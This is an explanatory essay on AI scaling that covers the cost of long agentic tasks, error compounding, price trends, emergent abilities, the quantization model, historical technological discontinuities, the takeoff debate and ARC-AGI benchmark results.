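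Costs can grow quickly on long tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests models on long tasks that they carry out by typing commands into a computer. The average attempt took 94 minutes and cost an estimated $48. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged $101 for each task it solved and $664 for each one it didn't. Across all models, the first hour accounted for 18 per cent of the spending and 58 per cent of the solutions, while the third accounted for 51 per cent of the spending and 21 per cent of the solutions. A solution in the third hour therefore cost about eight times as much as one in the first.

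Part of that increase occurs because the system resends the job's entire, growing history to the model at each step. The easier tasks also tend to be finished by the third hour. The figures therefore don't show that an extra hour on the same task has only an eighth of the value, but a customer would still have to pay the full bill.

### Small errors and long tasks

A common reply to Ord is that small gains in accuracy can be very useful. Suppose a task has many steps, one mistake ruins it, and a model gets each step right with probability p. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The number of steps it can complete half the time is

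H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising the success rate per step, p, from 99 to 99.9 per cent would barely show on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests make progress look slower than it is. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had earlier used similar assumptions to argue that errors accumulate until a long output is almost certain to go wrong. Both arguments use the same arithmetic, so the prospects for long tasks depend on how close p can get to 1.

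However, the reply works only if errors on actual tasks fall much faster than Kaplan's loss does as compute grows. When errors are rare, H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate only doubles the length of the task. If errors per step fell as slowly as the loss, doubling the length would still take a million times as much compute.

#### A test of pure execution

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told the models to answer without writing out reasoning.

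All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best, the largest Qwen3 model, was getting fewer than half of its running totals right. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, and the improvement showed no sign of slowing as size increased. Each model family had only three or four sizes, too few for the researchers to fit a scaling law.

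They also measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. With reasoning, the results were very different:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If every step were independent, GPT-5 would need to get 99.99 per cent of steps right, and Claude 4 Sonnet 99.95 per cent. That gap of 0.04 percentage points per step would produce a fivefold difference in task length. Newer models have overtaken these two from 2025, but the comparison shows that a short test can miss a large difference in how long a task models can complete.

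#### When steps are not independent

The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and present evidence against the first. They edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then checked how the model did on turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models coped better with a long, error-free record, but were still prone to repeating their own mistakes. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem.

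Errors that lead to further errors make long tasks harder than the formula predicts, while self-correction makes them easier. A model that makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps but fixes nine out of ten of those mistakes can complete about 693 steps instead of 69. In real work, people can often undo mistakes, and some steps matter much more than others, so a model's test score on single steps is a poor guide to how long a job it can handle.

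Ord has proposed a time-based version of the same model. As *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises it, an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. A system that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would then succeed 25 per cent of the time on two-hour tasks and 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes. Ord can therefore accept that greater reliability makes much longer tasks possible and still maintain that the compute it requires is expensive.

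### The price of a fixed capability

Running the best AI models is getting more expensive, while matching last year's best performance is getting much cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured both trends using past prices and the amount of text each model processed and wrote on three benchmarks, GPQA Diamond for science, AIME problems for maths and SWE-bench Verified for software repairs. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the best models on these tests rose three- to eighteenfold a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer. At these rates, if running today's best model on a test costs $100, matching its score next year will cost $10 to $20, and running next year's best model will cost $300 to $1,800.

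To separate better methods from other causes, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition leaves little profit margin in their prices. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, the researchers estimated that better methods made prices fall about threefold a year. This figure measures efficiency at inference, so it may differ from the estimates for training.

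Other studies have found much faster declines. Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with an earlier Epoch AI study by Ben Cottier and colleagues, which found that prices for a given performance might be falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year. That study measured the price per *token*, the word fragment by which companies bill for text. Newer models often use many more tokens per answer. If the price per token falls tenfold but the model writes five times as much, the price of an answer only halves. The Epoch AI study also covered a period starting a year earlier, in April 2023, when prices may have been falling unusually fast, and included far fewer models.

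Even within one study, the rate of price decline depends on the level of performance, so a single figure for "the price of intelligence" hides most of the variation. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

It is difficult to reconstruct what a completed task cost in the past. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) has price records for 3,208 models over 31 months, but the price of a task also depends on how much text each model writes, and the available counts date from July and August 2026. The paper applies these counts to all earlier months, so two-thirds of its per-task prices depend on a measurement made later.

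Falling prices answer part of Ord's worry, since a capability that is too expensive to use widely today may be affordable in a year or two, but they don't make the next capability cheap. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond constant, progress on it was only about half as fast, although the effect on the maths and software tests was much smaller. Cheap copies of an older model also can't always replace a better one. Tadepalli doubts, for example, that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than the renowned AI researcher Alec Radford.

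### Equal gains for equal multiples

Ho and colleagues' equation lets us restate the hierarchy argument using points on an index instead of conceptual levels. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap of 1.05. With methods and data held fixed, a gain of that size takes e^(1.05/0.168), or about 520, times as much compute. A second gain of the same size multiplies compute by 520 again, to about 270,000 times the original amount. Premise 2 describes the same pattern for conceptual levels.

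The equation also fits the pace of progress. Fivefold annual growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or about 0.27 points a year, and better methods and data add about 0.30. The sum is close to the 0.55 points a year by which the best models have improved. So exponential growth in inputs has produced roughly linear gains on this scale, and slightly more than half of the gain came from better methods and data.

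The multiple of 520 is very uncertain. The values of k from the three Llama families give multiples ranging from about 190 to 6,300. Each family had only four models, and the researchers assumed a straight line within each family when they estimated k.

The linear result also depends on the index. Ho and colleagues found that a model's score predicts the logarithm of its *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. On their fit, one extra point multiplies the horizon by about 40. Combined with k, this implies that the horizon grows roughly as compute to the power 0.62, so doubling compute multiplies it by about 1.5. The same models therefore show linear gains on the index and exponential gains in task length. If the simple formula for steps holds, tripling compute would roughly halve the error rate per step, whereas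 halving the loss takes a millionfold increase.

Either way, slower growth in compute would slow progress. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. The leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that once these companies have most of the chips, their compute can grow only about as fast as total production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

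If training compute also grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, its contribution on Ho and colleagues' scale would fall from 0.27 to 0.15 points a year. Total progress would slow by about a fifth if methods and data kept improving at the same rate. They might not, because the largest known efficiency gains grew with the scale of training.

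## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but people use models to perform tasks. Several successively larger models may fail at a particular task before an even larger one succeeds. If such thresholds are real, smooth growth in the inputs could still produce sudden changes in what AI can do.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, started the debate. They called an ability *emergent* if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so that nobody could forecast it by extending the smaller models' results. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³. Wei and colleagues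 found dozens of similar cases, including these:

| Task | Models | Compute at the jump (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
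| Word in Context, telling apart senses of a word | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the threshold for handling one or two more digits could lie anywhere between those sizes. The 13-fold difference in compute between the two models is therefore weak evidence for premise 2, because the extra digits may have needed much less.

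Thresholds also move when the method changes. Training LaMDA models to write out their working began to help with eight-digit addition at only 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Wei and colleagues warn that better training data can also lower a threshold. They report that when GPT-3 failed Word in Context, its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and more compute, so people should be careful about declaring a task out of reach. The leading models are now far past all these thresholds. Grok 4's training run used about 200 times as much compute as PaLM's.

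### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Token accuracies multiply like the success rates of steps in a long task, so if a 20-token answer counts only when every token is right, a model with accuracy p per token succeeds with probability p²⁰.

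| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

The first two columns describe the same models. A chart of whole answers would show almost nothing and then a steep climb, while a chart of wrong tokens would show steady improvement. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets 70 per cent of tokens right gets only about one answer in 1,250 right, so it will most likely score zero on a test with 100 questions.

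Multiple-choice scores can jump for a different reason. The model gets the mark if it gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, a rise in that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a wrong answer into a right one. If many questions are near that point, a small improvement across them can raise the score sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how ability is measured, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the jump disappeared, although the answers were the same. When they gave credit only for fully correct answers but added more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also created jumps where nobody had reported any, for example by giving an image-recognition network credit only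 if it classified several handwritten digits in a row correctly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" is most often quoted for its finding that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appear under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that scoring creates the apparent jumps, because both rules are very common. Rescoring the same answers under a different rule is much more convincing.

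Their formula also implies that strict scoring mostly makes success come later. Suppose the loss per token on some task halves every time the model becomes four times as large. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of answers right then takes about 480 times as many parameters, whether an answer has one token or 20. With 20 tokens, the rise happens in models 400 times as large as with one token. On a logarithmic axis of model size, a longer answer therefore moves the curve to the right without making it steeper. Strict scoring can explain a long flat stretch, but an abrupt rise also requires errors on the task to fall quickly.

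### Does the explanation remove the jump?

Some tasks require the whole answer to be correct. A payment to an account number with one wrong digit doesn't arrive, and a program with one wrong token often doesn't run. For such tasks, a rise in the score from 1 to 82 per cent is a large practical change, even if the reason for it is arithmetical, and the number of wrong tokens is a misleading measure.

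Schaeffer and colleagues accept part of this. They write that the best scoring rule arguably depends on human preferences, and that their paper should not be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

The critique is a much stronger argument against the idea that jumps are unpredictable, and *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets it that way. Anyone who had measured 0.80 and then 0.90 per token could have predicted the rise in complete answers. In a later experiment with 25 collections of training text, described in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), researchers used continuous scores from very small models to predict which collection would produce the better model.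 The small models used 0.01 per cent of the final compute, and the predictions were right over 80 per cent of the time on five benchmarks.

### Thresholds in training loss

A smoother scoring rule doesn't always remove the threshold. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 datasets and plotted the results against training loss instead of size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

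On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of maths word problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues then replaced exam accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability the model assigned to the correct option. This also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2.

They got a less clear result with the *Brier score*, another continuous measure, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold too. But a Brier score can improve without the model getting any better at identifying the right answer. On a question with four options, a model that puts all the probability on a random option averages 1.5, and it could halve that to 0.75 just by spreading the probability evenly. This also weakens one of Schaeffer and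 colleagues' tests, in which LaMDA's jumps disappeared after a switch to the Brier score.

Once the loss fell below these thresholds, though, scores climbed gradually rather than jumping. The 2.2 threshold is specific to this mixture of text and this way of splitting it into tokens, so it can't be applied to other models. But for a given training recipe, loss falls predictably as compute increases, so a loss threshold is also a compute threshold. Someone who had tested only models with a loss above 2.2 would have seen no sign of progress on the exams, even with a continuous measure.

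### Models of the same size can differ

Most charts of emergence show one model at each size, because training is expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained small networks hundreds of times with different *random seeds*, which set the starting parameters and the order of the training data. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that handled the longer sums well and a group that did badly.

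The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew. Suppose the chance of success at four sizes is 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent. A researcher who trains one model at each size could easily see the two smaller models fail and the two larger ones pass, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size, while another researcher could see it appear at the second.

Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold. No run with fewer than three layers fell into the successful group. Some three-layer runs did, although most runs succeeded only in much deeper networks. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so the scoring method didn't create them.

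They found something similar in a larger model, Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters. They made 80 versions by resetting its upper layer at random, rather than training each from scratch, and trained them further on news and exam questions. When 10 per cent of this data was exam questions, one group of runs scored near zero, which is worse than guessing, because those models hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The other group scored 25 per cent or more. With 1.5 billion parameters, all the runs scored around chance or better. Much of this jump therefore came from learning to answer with a valid letter, which may also explain part of the sudden rise on MMLU in other studies. It can't fully explain the threshold Du and colleagues found, because their maths problems weren't multiple choice.

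*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks inside models while an ability appears. It uses the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout training, and compares ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but every model with 160 million parameters or more did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

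The change coincided with new *attention patterns*. Attention is the part of the model that determines which earlier tokens feed into the next prediction. The researchers inserted the patterns from just after the jump into the copy from just before it. The earlier copy could then do the task, so it had failed before because it lacked those patterns.

An artificial task shows why learning such a pattern can be abrupt. A network receives 16 binary digits and has to determine whether three particular digits contain an odd or even number of ones. If it has found only two of the three, its guesses are still no better than chance, so partial progress doesn't improve its score under any scoring rule. During training, the loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. When the researchers pushed the network's attention towards the right digits, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

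All these networks are tiny by current standards, and nobody repeats a frontier training run dozens of times to see how often an ability appears. But the results are a good reason to distrust any precise threshold based on a single run at each size.

### The quantization model

If abilities arrive abruptly, it may seem odd that the loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how both can happen. They suppose that predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills, which they call *quanta*, such as knowing a fact or continuing a numbered list. A model either has a skill or lacks it. Some skills are useful much more often than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. Finally, they assume that the usefulness of skills follows a power law: the k-th most common skill helps with a share of predictions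 proportional to

1 / k^(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. After a model has learned n skills, the loss that remains comes from all the rarer ones. Adding up their shares gives

loss above the floor ∝ 1 / n^α

which is a power law again.

For example, suppose the most common skill is needed for 1/2 of all predictions, the next for 1/6, the next for 1/12, and the k-th for 1/(k(k+1)). These shares add up to 1. Each skill the model hasn't learned adds 1 to the loss on every prediction that needs it. Once the model has learned the n most common skills, its average loss above the floor is 1/(n+1).

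| Skills learned | Average loss above the floor | Drop due to the latest skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.018 |
| 15 | 0.063 | 0.0042 |
| 31 | 0.031 | 0.0010 |
| 63 | 0.016 | 0.00025 |

Someone who tests only the 63rd skill sees complete failure and then complete success. The same event lowers the average loss by 0.00025, which is far too small to notice. The loss curve looks smooth because it consists of many such drops.

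#### The cost of each new skill

Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill uses the same number of parameters, so twice the parameters can hold twice as many skills. They also assume that a model needs a certain number of examples of each skill, so a skill that is half as common takes twice as much text to learn. In the Pythia models, they measured α at about 0.083. At that value, doubling the number of skills takes twice the parameters and about 2.1 times the text, or roughly 4.2 times the compute, since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times text.

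If compute grows fivefold a year, the number of skills in this model slightly more than doubles each year. That is exponential growth, and it contradicts premise 2 if each skill counts as a step. But the new skills are increasingly rare, and each doubling reduces the loss above the floor by only about 6 per cent. The same model can also produce steady steps if each ability in a series is a tenth as common in the training text as the one before. Each ability needs ten times as much text as the one before, so if data grows exponentially, the abilities appear at regular intervals. The forecast therefore depends on whether you count all skills or only those in such a series.

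#### Tests of the model

The theory works well on a task built to fit it. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 odd-or-even puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned individual puzzles suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a power law.

The pattern is less clear in language. On some tokens, the Pythia models' loss fell at one model size, but on most it fell at several. Michaud and colleagues suggest that tokens that improve at several sizes depend on several skills at once. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough hidden skills can produce almost any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues admit that it may be simpler to treat learning as smooth, and that with only one run per size, some of the sudden drops may be noise.

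"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also looks for the skills directly. It takes 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and groups those that seemed to rely on the same parameters. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. If the theory is right, group sizes should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The two agree within that uncertainty, but the range is very wide. Halving the loss above the floor takes thousands of times as many skills if the exponent is −1.08, and about 18 times as many if it is −1.24.

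Later work supports the idea of hidden jumps better than it supports the rest of the model. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, 2025) studied a network learning to add three-digit numbers. They grouped examples by when the loss on each one fell, and the groups matched the digit positions. They then split each example's loss by the direction in which the parameters were moving, and found a further skill, carrying a digit, that the ordinary loss curves had hidden.

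The theory has predicted the speed of learning less well. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with the number of training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory and suggests that neural networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. A smooth power law alone isn't evidence for the theory. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites experiments in which neural networks showed power-law scaling on data without any obvious power law in it, such as random walks through a network of points.

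The model also treats skills as independent, a weakness that Michaud and colleagues acknowledge and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) addresses. Adding long numbers, for example, clearly depends on adding single digits. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. That ordering is closer to Kurzweil's hierarchy than a simple list of skills, but it doesn't show how much more compute a combined skill takes than its components, and premise 2 depends on that figure.

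## Does progress come in steps from one method to the next?

AI improves when developers switch methods as well as when they make models larger. Kurzweil's forecasts depend on such switches. In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on Edge, he describes the history of computing as a chain of S-curves, one for each paradigm. Each curve levels off as engineers exhaust the paradigm's potential, but by then another paradigm has taken over, so the overall trend stays exponential. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes without losing the vacuum, they turned to transistors. Kurzweil counts five paradigms in the twentieth century, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and expects three-dimensional chips to be the sixth.

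Kurzweil thinks successors arrive because the limits of an old paradigm, once visible, push people to look for a new one. That explains why people search, but not why they would find one. In his own reply, he accepts that transport is an exception, resting at the top of an S-curve, and explains that communication technology now meets many of the same needs. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a much longer wait, in the height of structures. Egyptian builders raised the record from 13 metres to 146.5 metres within about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

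Even an endless series of new methods wouldn't guarantee exponential growth. The table shows an invented example in which four methods follow one another, with the ceiling each one reaches and when it reaches it.

| Method | Ceilings rise tenfold, equal waits | Ceilings rise by 10, equal waits | Ceilings rise tenfold, each wait twice the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 in year 5 | 10 in year 5 | 10 in year 5 |
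| Second | 100 in year 10 | 20 in year 10 | 100 in year 15 |
| Third | 1,000 in year 15 | 30 in year 15 | 1,000 in year 35 |
| Fourth | 10,000 in year 20 | 40 in year 20 | 10,000 in year 75 |

All three histories are chains of S-curves. The first is exponential, doubling about every 18 months, and the second is linear. In the third, capability grows roughly as time to the power 3.3, which eventually falls behind any exponential.

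Kurzweil's chain therefore needs each new method to bring about the same multiple of improvement after about the same wait. Computing hardware has changed paradigm several times, which gives some basis for estimating both. Modern language models have had only one clear change, from pretraining alone to pretraining followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, and an average wait can't be estimated from one change. The newer method also builds on the older one, whereas transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

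### How often technologies jump

When a new method takes over, the trend may change gradually or jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) looks for such jumps, or discontinuities, in 38 trends, from ship sizes to superconductors. It measures the size of each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a quantity stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 units a year. After five more years at that rate it would reach 610, but an invention takes it to 800 instead. The extra 190 units would have taken 95 years at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

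Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a century. Many of these discontinuities come from sparse or noisy data, so Grace also judged which ones clearly broke with the past trend. Only ten events produced a clear break of more than a century, among them the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and a pyramid. Such breaks account for about 14 per cent of progress in an average trend. AI Impacts chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are more like an upper bound than an estimate for technology in general.

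The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the warships that AI Impacts used for comparison had been growing along a steeper curve, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

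Gradual progress can produce a jump if the new method has to pass a threshold first. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a fast ocean liner. Planes got steadily faster, but for years none had the range to cross the Atlantic. The first to fly across nonstop, in 1919, averaged about four times the liners' record speed, so the transatlantic record rose all at once after sixteen years of improvement in aircraft. Someone following the trends in aircraft speed and range could have predicted the jump.

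A jump may also be the start of faster growth. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, people who have just seen a jump should expect progress to stay faster than it was before.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of even ten years' worth of progress. Chess ratings rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the deep network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend. The chess result is fairly strong evidence, but the ImageNet result is weaker because the trend before AlexNet covered only two years.

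### Is human-level AI a special case?

In a separate review, AI Impacts considered reasons to expect a jump near human-level AI even if most technologies don't have one. It found none convincing but treats the question as open. One argument is that general intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, which someone could discover in one step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, but jumps are still rare.

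Another argument is that software is easy to copy, so once one human-level system exists, there could soon be a huge number of them. But this is true of any program, and copying can magnify a jump that has already happened but not create one. For example, a company that writes a better audio player can put it on millions of machines, where it replaces a player that was slightly worse.

The argument from uneven skills is harder to dismiss. A machine can replace a person only when it is good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better than the person at some parts. Self-driving cars, for example, might be much better than people at noticing cyclists by the time they are safe enough for every road, so cycling could abruptly become safer when the cars become common. AI Impacts answers that any change from one kind of system to another would have this effect, and that people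 can usually hand over part of a job first. The second reply works only where doing part of the job is useful, and a plane that could fly only halfway across the Atlantic was no use to someone going to New York.

The review also relies on jumps being very rare, and AI Impacts had verified only about five when it wrote the review. After the larger study, Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though "still not that common".

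### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the choice of metric

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected the AI revolution to be gradual, like the Industrial Revolution. The blogger Scott Alexander recounts this in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which is mostly about Yudkowsky's later dispute with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. According to the essay that Yudkowsky and Christiano went through together in 2021, their main disagreement is about the period before superintelligent AI exists, not after.

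Christiano expects a mediocre version of any important ability to come before an excellent one. Mediocre AI would be worth a lot of money, so companies would build it and the world would change visibly before the most powerful systems arrived. He therefore forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Yudkowsky thinks AI could behave more like a nuclear pile, where a little more uranium takes the reaction from dying out to sustaining itself. A system just below the critical point might have little economic effect, so people watching the economy would see no warning. Nuclear weapons show that a technology can improve this abruptly. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT by weight, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. But AI Impacts found no clear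 sign that they made explosive power cheaper, so even this jump looks much less abrupt when measured by cost.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In a later discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano doubted that AlphaGo was as big a jump as Yudkowsky believed. He asked whether Yudkowsky would expect neural networks to produce a noticeable jump in a graph of chess programs' strength. AI Impacts' chess record is smooth, which supports Christiano's view, but it stops in 2018, before most of the leading programs adopted neural networks.

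A serious objection to Christiano's view is that somebody can nearly always find a smooth metric afterwards. AlphaGo's rating may have climbed steadily inside DeepMind while everyone else saw a sudden jump to champion level. If people choose the metric after seeing the result, they can't test the claim that progress is smooth, or the claim that it is abrupt, since a strict enough scoring rule can produce a jump in almost any history. A fair test requires naming the metric in advance, as Christiano did with world output, although output measures AI's effects and could lag well behind its capability.

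### ARC-AGI and the arrival of reasoning models

Chollet published his ARC puzzles in 2019, before anyone knew how large language models would do on them, so nobody chose this metric to fit the result. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private set scored 97 and 98 per cent. OpenAI's models did far worse for years and then improved very quickly. Most of the scores below are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and o1's is from Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*.

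| Model | Year | ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| o1 | 2024 | 32% |
| o3 (preview) | December 2024 | 75.7% |
| o3 (preview), 172 times the compute | December 2024 | 87.5% |

The last three rows are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. Chollet argues that a model like GPT-4 stores millions of small procedures and fetches whichever one fits the question, so it fails on a puzzle that needs a new one. A reasoning model can combine procedures it already has by trying different chains of reasoning. He admits that he is speculating about how o3 works, but he is confident that more compute would not have got GPT-4 to these scores.

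The results support him up to a point. Scores rose five points over four years of larger models and more data, then 70 points within a year with a new method. But OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The model also made many attempts at each puzzle, six in the cheaper setting and 1,024 in the other. Even the cheaper setting cost $26 a puzzle, about five times as much as paying a person. The new method, practice on similar puzzles and a lot of computation all contributed to the jump, and nobody can tell from these figures how much each added.

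The jump also looks smaller in some comparisons. Simple brute-force search had scored up to 50 per cent years earlier, and a hybrid of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with genetic algorithms had reached 53 per cent. A large ensemble of low-compute entries to ARC Prize's own contest could score 81 per cent on a different hidden set. But o3 was the first general-purpose language model to do so well. On a log-odds scale, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 was 2.2 units and the gain from o1 to o3 was 1.9, which looks more like two large steps in one year than a single leap in December.

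Reasoning models may have arrived the way transatlantic flight did. A long chain of reasoning is of little use if each step is likely to go wrong. Models had been getting more reliable for years, but that may have made little difference on the puzzles until they were reliable enough for long chains to work. This is only a guess, but it would explain how scores could improve suddenly while the underlying models improved smoothly.

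#### The second and third versions

ARC Prize responded with a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. At least two ordinary people solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it. Early tests suggested that o3 might score below 30 per cent, and the version OpenAI released in April 2025 scored below 10 per cent. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 98 per cent on the first version, where it cost 52 cents a puzzle.

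ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it, and is scored on both success and the number of actions taken. By ARC Prize's figures, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

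Astra also has a second score, 99.9 per cent, from a different *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes that Astra selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

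| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

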